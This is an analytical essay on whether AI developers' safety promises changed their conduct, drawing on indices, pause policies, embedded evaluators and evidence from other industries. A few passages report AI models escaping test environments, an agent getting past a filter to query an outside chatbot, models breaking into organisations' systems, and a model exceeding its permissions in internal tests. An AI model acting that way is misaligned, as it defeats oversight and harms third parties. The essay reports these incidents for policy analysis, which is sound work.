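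Tegmark's reply does not fully answer the objection. Some of the indicators will always count against a company that publishes its weights. One measures how well a model's safeguards survive further training by users, and safeguards are much harder to preserve once anyone can change the weights. Whether this is unfair depends on what the index is for. If publishing weights makes misuse harder to prevent, a safety index should reflect that.

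But the objection explains only part of Mistral's score. A company that publishes its weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy and a safety framework, and Mistral had promised the framework in Seoul. Z.ai also publishes open models and came fifth. Open weights don't guarantee openness about other things either, since Mistral was also in the lowest group of the Transparency Index, even though developers of open models scored higher on average than the others. The institute could answer the objection by publishing a second ranking that leaves out the indicators an open developer cannot meet.

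## Testing whether a promise changed behaviour

A company can keep a promise that didn't change its behaviour. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 four months before it promised the White House to report on its models, so its later cards kept the promise, but it might have published them anyway. A promise can also change a company's behaviour even if the company breaks it. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got far less than the promised 20% of the company's computing power, but it may still have got more than it would have without the announcement.

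Indices mostly measure whether companies did what they said they would. It is harder to measure a promise's additional effect, which is the part of a change in behaviour that would not have happened without the promise.

### Four tests

Nobody can observe what a company would have done if it had promised nothing, but four questions help an assessor make a reasonable estimate.

1. **Did the practice begin after the promise?** If the company was already doing it, the promise can't have started it, though it may have kept it going. A later start is only weak evidence, because companies adopted many new practices after 2023 as their models became more capable.
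2. **Did it cost the company something?** Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it. Delaying a release or showing secrets to outsiders is expensive, so a company that does either is more likely to be responding to something beyond its ordinary business interests.
3. **Did signers change more than non-signers?** All developers face much the same news, customers and competitors. Comparing signers with companies that promised nothing removes part of that shared influence.
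4. **Did it survive commercial pressure?** Many promises are easy to keep until a launch date approaches or a competitor releases a better model.

The third test is the most useful when there is enough data. For example, an index might score two groups of developers just before a promise and again a year later.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Non-signers | 40 | 55 | +15 |

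Signers improved by 20 points and non-signers by 15, so at most 5 points can be credited to signing. Even that assumes the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. If the companies that chose to sign were already keener to improve, they would probably have improved faster anyway. If that explains 3 of the 5 points, signing added only 2.

Comparing signers with non-signers can also miss an effect. Customers may come to expect every developer to do what the signers promised, so non-signers improve too. The promise would then have influenced the whole industry without widening the gap between the groups.

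### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues gave higher scores to the companies that signed in July 2023 than to those that signed in September, but this difference doesn't pass the third test. Both groups signed, and nobody had scored either group on the same questions beforehand. The selection of large developers that already published more for the July group could explain the whole gap.

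Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first commitments, drew on a review of the signatories' actions by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders who reported flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All three had paid for reports of ordinary software flaws before 2023, so they could claim to have kept this promise at little extra cost.

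Commercial pressure seems to have shortened safety testing in at least one case. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company rushed through its tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI did test the model before release, as it had promised, but if the account is right, the promise did little to ensure that testing got enough time.

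### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to test because they set a deadline, February 2025, for publishing a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories.

Ten of the 12 were original signatories. Magic and Nvidia were the others.

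| When the framework first appeared | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| June 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (as a draft) |
| Not in METR's count by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

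The promise can't have caused the first three frameworks, which already existed, but it probably caused some of the seven that followed. Six companies published in February, the month of the deadline, and they are unlikely to have all chosen that month independently. European officials were also drafting a code that would call for such frameworks, but the related legal duties did not begin until August 2025.

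This is the best evidence on record that a promise changed what AI companies did, but the change was publishing a document, which takes little effort. Six of the 16 original signatories still did not publish one that METR counted, and they faced no penalty.

The documents also left out part of what the companies had promised. In Seoul they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Of the original 16 signatories, nine had conditions for halting deployment and only six had conditions for halting development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

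There are too few non-signers to make a good comparison. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, seven had signed in Seoul, and five of those had published a full framework. Neither of the two non-signers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had one. If signing made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that both non-signers were among the four companies without a full framework. Both are also Chinese, as is Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which signed but had no framework either, so country explains the pattern about as well as signing does.

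Later frameworks are harder to attribute to the Seoul commitments, because California's transparency law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026. The institute also linked the fuller versions that companies had recently published to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

### What pressure from graders achieved

Companies sometimes disclose information they had not promised to disclose, because someone asks for it and will publish a score. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 14 developers on the 100 indicators that the first edition had applied to ten. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but this time they asked developers to submit reports. In the process, developers disclosed information that had not been public before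 on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The average score on the index rose from 37 to 58. If each new disclosure earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, so they account for nearly four fifths of the 21-point rise. The timing also suggests that the index prompted these disclosures, since the new information appeared in reports that the developers had written for it.

Outside pressure can make companies more open within months, at least when they already have the information and only need to write it down. It is less clear whether it changes how they build models. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers remained opaque about copyright, data workers and the effects of their products, where an honest answer might lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity.

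The developers took part voluntarily and may have been more willing than others to disclose information. The pressure also did not last. Far fewer of the companies contacted agreed to write a report the following year.

The Future of Life Institute's survey had a similar success. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Tegmark, the institute's head, told Axios in 2026 that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He may be right, but he has a reason to want this to be true, and evidence from the companies would be more convincing.

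### How companies changed their promises to pause

A promise to stop work until safeguards are ready could cost a developer more than any other promise in this field, and four leading companies have weakened theirs.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: no pause if the company lacks a significant lead over competitors |
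| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing any model whose risk stays "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: safeguards still required at that level, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back deployment or development, or take other steps, if a model reaches a warning threshold before safeguards are ready | February 2025: measures presented as recommendations for the industry, which work only if other developers match them |
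| Meta | February 2025: "we will stop development" if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Revised framework, which outside reviewers judged weaker |

Anthropic's change was the most striking because its promise had been the best known. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force in late 2025, already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made that exception much closer to the rule. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models.

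A promise to stop only when a company has a lead will rarely bind anyone. Among five similar companies, at most one can be clearly ahead, so at least four would be free to continue at any time. Outsiders also can't check the condition, because a company judges its lead partly from secret information about unreleased models. The argument for the condition is still a serious one, because if one company stops, a less careful developer may reach the dangerous capability only a little later.

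In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This gives readers more reason to question the reviewers' judgment of how much harm the changes did than their claim that the changes happened, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

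By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. According to the institute, each proposal required several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. None defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end. The companies had earlier promised to stop on their own, but none had yet agreed to be the first to stop under the new proposals.

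The promises to pause did badly on the fourth test. Still, the rewriting suggests that companies thought the old wording had some force, because they would have had little reason to change a promise that nobody expected to affect a decision. California's law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that doubts it could keep a strict promise now has a legal incentive to write a looser one. That may have been another reason for the rewriting.

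### Why companies paused in 2026

Only weeks after the reviewers published their finding, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work.

OpenAI announced in August that for two weeks it had paused training aimed at deployment. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

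These pauses meet the cost test better than most of what companies did under their commitments, because they delayed products and held up expensive research. Both companies paused without waiting for their competitors to do the same.

The promise explains part of OpenAI's conduct. Its framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stronger controls, much as the framework requires. The same framework was in force earlier in the summer, but it was not enough to stop the tests in which OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

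Anthropic's case also suggests that a developer can pause without a standing promise to do so. The company paused after disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Six months earlier, it had dropped its broad promise to pause.

The incidents are harder to separate from the outside pressure that followed them. OpenAI's August pause came after Hugging Face had made the attack public, when OpenAI was answering to journalists and state officials as well as its own engineers. The September pause is better evidence that an incident can be enough to prompt a pause, because OpenAI acted within days of an event it discovered and reported itself, although it knew even then that outsiders were watching closely.

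The incidents are probably the best explanation for the pauses, with outside pressure making them longer or broader. To test this, an assessor would need to know how the companies responded to serious incidents that never became public. If they resumed work within hours, publicity mattered more than the danger.

All these pauses were fairly short or covered only part of the company's work. They show that a company will stop to repair faults in its own systems. Holding back a model for a year while a competitor sells something similar is a much larger step, and no frontier developer is known to have done that.

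### How far companies have admitted embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit independent evaluators who would work inside the company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". The promise is recent, and specific enough to track almost week by week.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own reports, disclose the access they had, have no other significant business with the companies they examine, and accept no payment that depends on the findings.

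Anthropic's first partner fitted those conditions poorly. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which Anthropic published the same day as the letter, announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture, a consulting firm, earns money by helping clients adopt AI, and had announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

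The hardest negotiations concerned publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions, though it did reserve the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

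Some concern about secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator could learn a training method at one company and reveal it at the next, even by accident. The companies discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems better, because employees may speak less freely to evaluators when colleagues are watching.

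On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and practices; six METR staff have office space, company hardware and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
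| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain in public |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
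| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, in a six-week pilot | Publication after redaction |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the promise. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other partners have narrower access. The company plans three tiers, and only the upper two would let evaluators publish without its approval.

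OpenAI's programme has more partners but allows each of them to do less. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

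Apollo also can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gap is.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and the article's headline overstates the evidence, since the assessors can publish unfavourable findings. Still, its account of the restrictions largely matches those of Apollo and others.

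Goodfire's role is the hardest to count as outside scrutiny. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it looked much like contract work and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He welcomed the programme as a whole and considered the partners credible, but his conclusion that it fell short of Altman's promise seems right. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

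OpenAI may well be keeping a different promise. It linked the programme to the White House accord of 29 September, which does not promise outsiders an employee's level of access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. An assessor should score the two separately, so that keeping the weaker promise is not mistaken for keeping the stronger one.

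By December, Anthropic had put the September promise into practice with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun a limited version with several. It was too early to judge the results, because Apollo's four months, counted from the announcement, end in March 2027, and Transluce's six weeks end in late December at the earliest. Besides Amodei and Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the idea in posts linked from the forum's letter, but these posts do not themselves give evaluators access to the companies' buildings.

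The four tests give mixed results here. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, so neither relationship began with the promise. The time and access are new. METR and its colleague from Redwood had only six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The access burdens both companies because it exposes their secrets and takes up staff time.

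Outside pressure helped to produce the promise and may be helping to enforce it. Altman made his pledge after the Hugging Face attack had drawn public attention to the risks and after Anthropic had made a pledge of its own. California has since sued OpenAI over what its attorney general counts as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The announcement of the four assessors came just after the lawsuit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the negotiations had been under way since at least early October, so the suit can't have started them.

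### What data a proper test would need

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts wrote with the backing of more than 30 governments, judged that there is still limited evidence on how well risk-management practices work in the real world. That makes it even harder to know how much a promise to adopt one of these practices reduces risk.

In a better test, researchers would score likely signers and non-signers before the promise, then score them again on the same questions at set intervals. They would need the date each practice began, not only the date the company announced it. The dates matter most for security and staff vetting, where a company may have had a practice for years before mentioning it.

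Even with good records, there are few frontier developers to compare. Suppose there are ten signers and ten non-signers, and that companies' changes in score have a standard deviation of 15 points for reasons unrelated to the promise. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 6.7 points

so the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. An effect of 5 points, like the one in the invented example, would disappear in the noise. A study would need about 140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

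Comparing practices within each company would help show whether a promise changed behaviour. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 promised to protect model weights but not to screen staff. If their weight security then improved sharply and their staff screening did not, the promise would be a more plausible cause than a general rise in caution. The two practices would need to be about equally easy to improve, and researchers would have to choose which practices to compare before looking at the results.

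The Transparency Index could also run a small experiment. For each company, it could randomly select half of the questions the company has left unanswered, ask the company about those before publication, and score the other half from public documents alone. The difference in new disclosures between the two halves would show the effect of asking, without relying on which companies volunteer.

Much of the remaining evidence is inside the companies. An evaluator could find the document in which staff first proposed a safeguard, then check what reasons they gave and whether managers cited a public promise when they approved the cost. Decisions to reject a safeguard are just as important, but companies almost never publish them. Written reasons can be self-serving too, but a memo written before the promise is much harder to reinterpret than an interview given two years later. METR's agreement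 with Anthropic covers the company's practices as well as its models, so METR may be able to ask for such records.

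## Evidence from other industries

There are thousands of chemical plants, mines, restaurants and hospitals, and far fewer frontier developers, so researchers have been able to measure what happened when these facilities made promises or had to publish their records.

### Why a company might disclose without being told to

The economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued in 1981 that companies will often disclose the quality of their products voluntarily. They reasoned that customers treat silence as bad news, so every company except the worst has a reason to disclose.

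Suppose five firms sell products that look alike but are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Customers who can't tell them apart pay the average, $60. The two best firms publish proof of their quality so they can charge more. The three silent firms' products are now worth $40 on average, which gives the $60 firm a reason to publish too. That lowers the silent average to $30, so the $40 firm publishes. The last firm can stay silent, but customers can now infer that its product is worth $20.

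The argument depends on disclosure being free, checkable and noticed.

| Conditions | Firms that prove their quality | What a silent firm earns per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free, checkable and noticed | $100, $80, $60 and $40 | $20 |
| Publishing costs $25 per sale | $100 and $80 | $40 |
| Seven customers in ten don't notice silence and go on paying $60 | $100, $80 and $60 | $51 on average |
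| Nobody can check a claim | None, because all five can claim to be worth $100 | $60 |

In the second row, the $60 firm would keep only $35 after paying to publish, so it prefers to be taken for an average silent firm.

People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with good information revealed it and players with worse information often kept quiet. Many of the players who had to guess the withheld information assumed it was better than it was, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

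All three conditions are weak for AI developers. Tests cost money and their results can reveal secrets, outsiders can't check most claims about security, and few customers read a system card. The theory also assumes that customers care about what the company is hiding. If a thief uses stolen weights to attack a hospital, most victims will never have bought anything from the developer. A customer who knew a developer's defences were poor might still pay full price for a good model. This fits the White House scores, in which far more companies earned the point for describing their models' abilities than for reporting safety evaluations.

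### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

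The programme resembled the AI commitments of 2023. It required companies to set goals for reducing pollution but did not say how large the reductions should be. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for falling short.

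The best-known test of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined the programme, so King and Lenox had comparable figures for members and non-members. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

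The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that did not. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. The gap was smaller for individual plants, at about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. Members also did worse when King and Lenox measured how each firm moved relative to its peers, but this difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for lasting differences between firms. The study gives good evidence that members improved no faster than non-members, and weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

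The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and probably credited the programme with it. Comparing members with non-members, the third of the four tests of a promise, leads to the opposite conclusion. The comparison may still miss a benefit, because Responsible Care could have pushed non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them.

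Later research using more years of data reached a similar conclusion about pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds.

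Who bears the harm can explain the difference between these results. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary programme that spreads good practice can help a company do what is already in its interest. By the same reasoning, an AI developer is more likely to keep a promise to guard its model weights against a competitor than a promise to protect strangers from a model it has sold.

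The industry eventually tightened the programme. One of its representatives told Duke University's student newspaper in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report had credited his research with directly helping the programme live up to its promise. An unfavourable evaluation can apparently have some of the effect of a penalty, if someone has the data to conduct one.

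### The EPA's 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began writing to chief executives, asking them to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted national reductions of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and none had to set its own target. The EPA reported that the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

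The programme did not cause all of these cuts. The baseline was set three years before the programme began, so companies had made some of the cuts before anyone asked. Binding rules explain others. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* points out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was already forcing companies to stop using some of the chemicals on the list.

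A company counted as a participant in the programme even if only one of its plants took part, so a plant could share in the good publicity without doing anything. Some plants still made commitments of their own. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared plants that had made a commitment with those that had not, using 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. The more polluting plants were more likely to commit, but committing was not associated with any fall in their emissions of the 17 chemicals.

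This design would miss the programme's effect if a chief executive joined and then told every plant to cut emissions, because the two groups of plants would show no difference. Another study cited by Vidovic and Khanna, by Bi and Khanna, included plants whose parent companies had stayed out, and found a significant reduction among participants. Studies of whole companies have also given mixed results. In the wider set of case studies that Resources drew on, the estimated effects of voluntary programmes ranged from zero to 28%.

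### What the better programmes have in common

*Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) combined earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms. On average, firms outside the programmes improved their environmental performance nearly 8% more than firms inside them, and the gap was wider where members monitored themselves. A company can't use this average to decide whether to join a particular programme, because it combines strict programmes with very loose ones.

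A newer and larger review addresses that problem. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more rigorous rules did more to improve their members' environmental performance and profits. That gives careful companies a commercial reason to prefer a strict programme.

Independent checks seem to be among the rules that matter most, because poor performers have much less reason to join a scheme that may expose them. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires companies to undergo an independent audit to be certified. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted those with better environmental records, which then improved further. Responsible Care, by contrast,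 had attracted the dirtier firms.

Certification does not guarantee results. Resources for the Future's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviewed research on schemes that certify goods as responsibly produced and found only 14 studies with credible methods, six of which showed a benefit.

A government's record of who takes part in a voluntary programme is even weaker evidence of responsible conduct. The EPA's Performance Track programme recognised facilities as environmental leaders. *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, published in The Regulatory Review, compared members with similar facilities and found them no more responsible. Members differed in their greater interest in community outreach, and the article called them "extroverts". Assessors should therefore be cautious about giving AI companies credit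 for signing a statement or answering a survey.

Regulatory enforcement also affects whether companies keep voluntary promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to clean-air law between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the EPA to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

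This suggests that inspections will do more to make AI developers keep their promises than the threats that led them to make those promises. It is also a reason for some caution about commitments that developers make just after an incident, when state officials are already asking questions.

### What compulsory disclosure has achieved

A legal duty to publish avoids the main weakness of the 1981 argument because it also applies to the companies with the most to hide. The duty still works only if the information reaches someone who can put pressure on the company.

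Since 2010, American law has required mine owners with publicly traded securities to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to this rule with mines whose owners were not. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. These gains came with a fall of about 0.9% in output per worker. Putting the records in a document that investors and directors read seems to have improved safety.

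Sending information directly to customers also mattered for drinking water. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and rule violations, and larger suppliers had to mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that requiring suppliers to mail the reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't easily change their water supplier, so the pressure probably came through complaints and local politics. Suppliers test their own water, so part of the fall could reflect changes in testing.

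Laws on data breaches had a much smaller effect. In the 2000s, American states began requiring organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used the different dates on which states passed these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Of the cases here, this is the closest to the theft of model weights. Such laws are limited because an organisation can report only the thefts it discovers, and having to report them may discourage some companies from searching thoroughly.

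### Restaurant grades

Restaurants in Los Angeles County allow a direct comparison of compulsory and voluntary disclosure. In 1998 the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade after its hygiene inspection. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while elsewhere the owner could choose. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores rose under both rules, though somewhat less where display was optional. Customers also began to respond to differences in hygiene.

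Voluntary display of restaurant grade cards probably worked because inspection and grading were compulsory. Inspectors graded every restaurant on the same scale, and customers knew that each one had a card, so a restaurant that didn't display its card looked suspicious. By contrast, when an AI developer publishes no test results, outsiders can't tell whether it has bad results, ran no tests or didn't get round to publishing.

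Jin and Leslie's most famous result, that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%, is no longer good evidence that disclosure prevented illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began. Admissions fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The cards may still have made kitchens cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous to restaurants just below an A.

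### When disclosure does harm

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates among heart-bypass patients for individual surgeons and hospitals. A surgeon can improve this rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients who each face a 1% risk of death and 10 who each face a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 2.9%. If the surgeon declines the 10 sickest patients, the rate falls to 1% with no gain in skill.

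The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that a formula leaves out. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere. Surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but the overall result was higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients.

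An AI developer faces a similar temptation with the tests it has to publish. It can drop a test the model might fail, try less hard to draw out a dangerous ability, or avoid giving testers the version without safeguards. A rule that requires companies to report results, but doesn't specify how hard they must look for problems, gives an advantage to those that look least. One remedy is to let outsiders choose some of the tests. It would also help if regulators were more lenient about dangers a company finds and reports than about those it failed to look for.

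### How other industries enforce security rules

The studies so far mostly concern pollution and safety. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied security in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They examined American rules that protect chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government data, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

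They conclude that such rules need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Their cases show what happens when one of these is weak.

| Rules | Original arrangement | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Organisations assessed themselves | Audits found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards |
| Defence contractors | Contractors vouched for their own compliance | Audits in 2019 found that some had no multifactor login |
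| Power grid | An industry body set voluntary standards | Some companies did not fully follow them |
| Payment cards | An industry council relied partly on automated scans | Some scanners missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Chemical plants | A government department reviewed each site's security plan | Its cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without an update |

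The first two rows are directly relevant to AI developers' claims about their own security. The lowest of RAND's five security levels includes multifactor login, but some defence contractors that lacked it had told the government that they met its requirements. Some may have been mistaken rather than lying, since a manager can sincerely believe that a control is in place on every machine when it isn't. Many of these contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

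A voluntary scheme can become law at the industry's own request, as happened with the power grid. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, electricity companies set up a body to write reliability standards. It could not enforce them, and it asked Congress for the power to do so. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The companies still helped to write the rules, so they kept some influence over how practical the rules were.

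A law alone is not enough either. The American health department oversees more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000. The law behind the chemical-plant rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. In most of the cases, regulators used penalties sparingly and gave companies a chance to fix faults first, which suggests that the threat of penalties is much of the reason companies comply.

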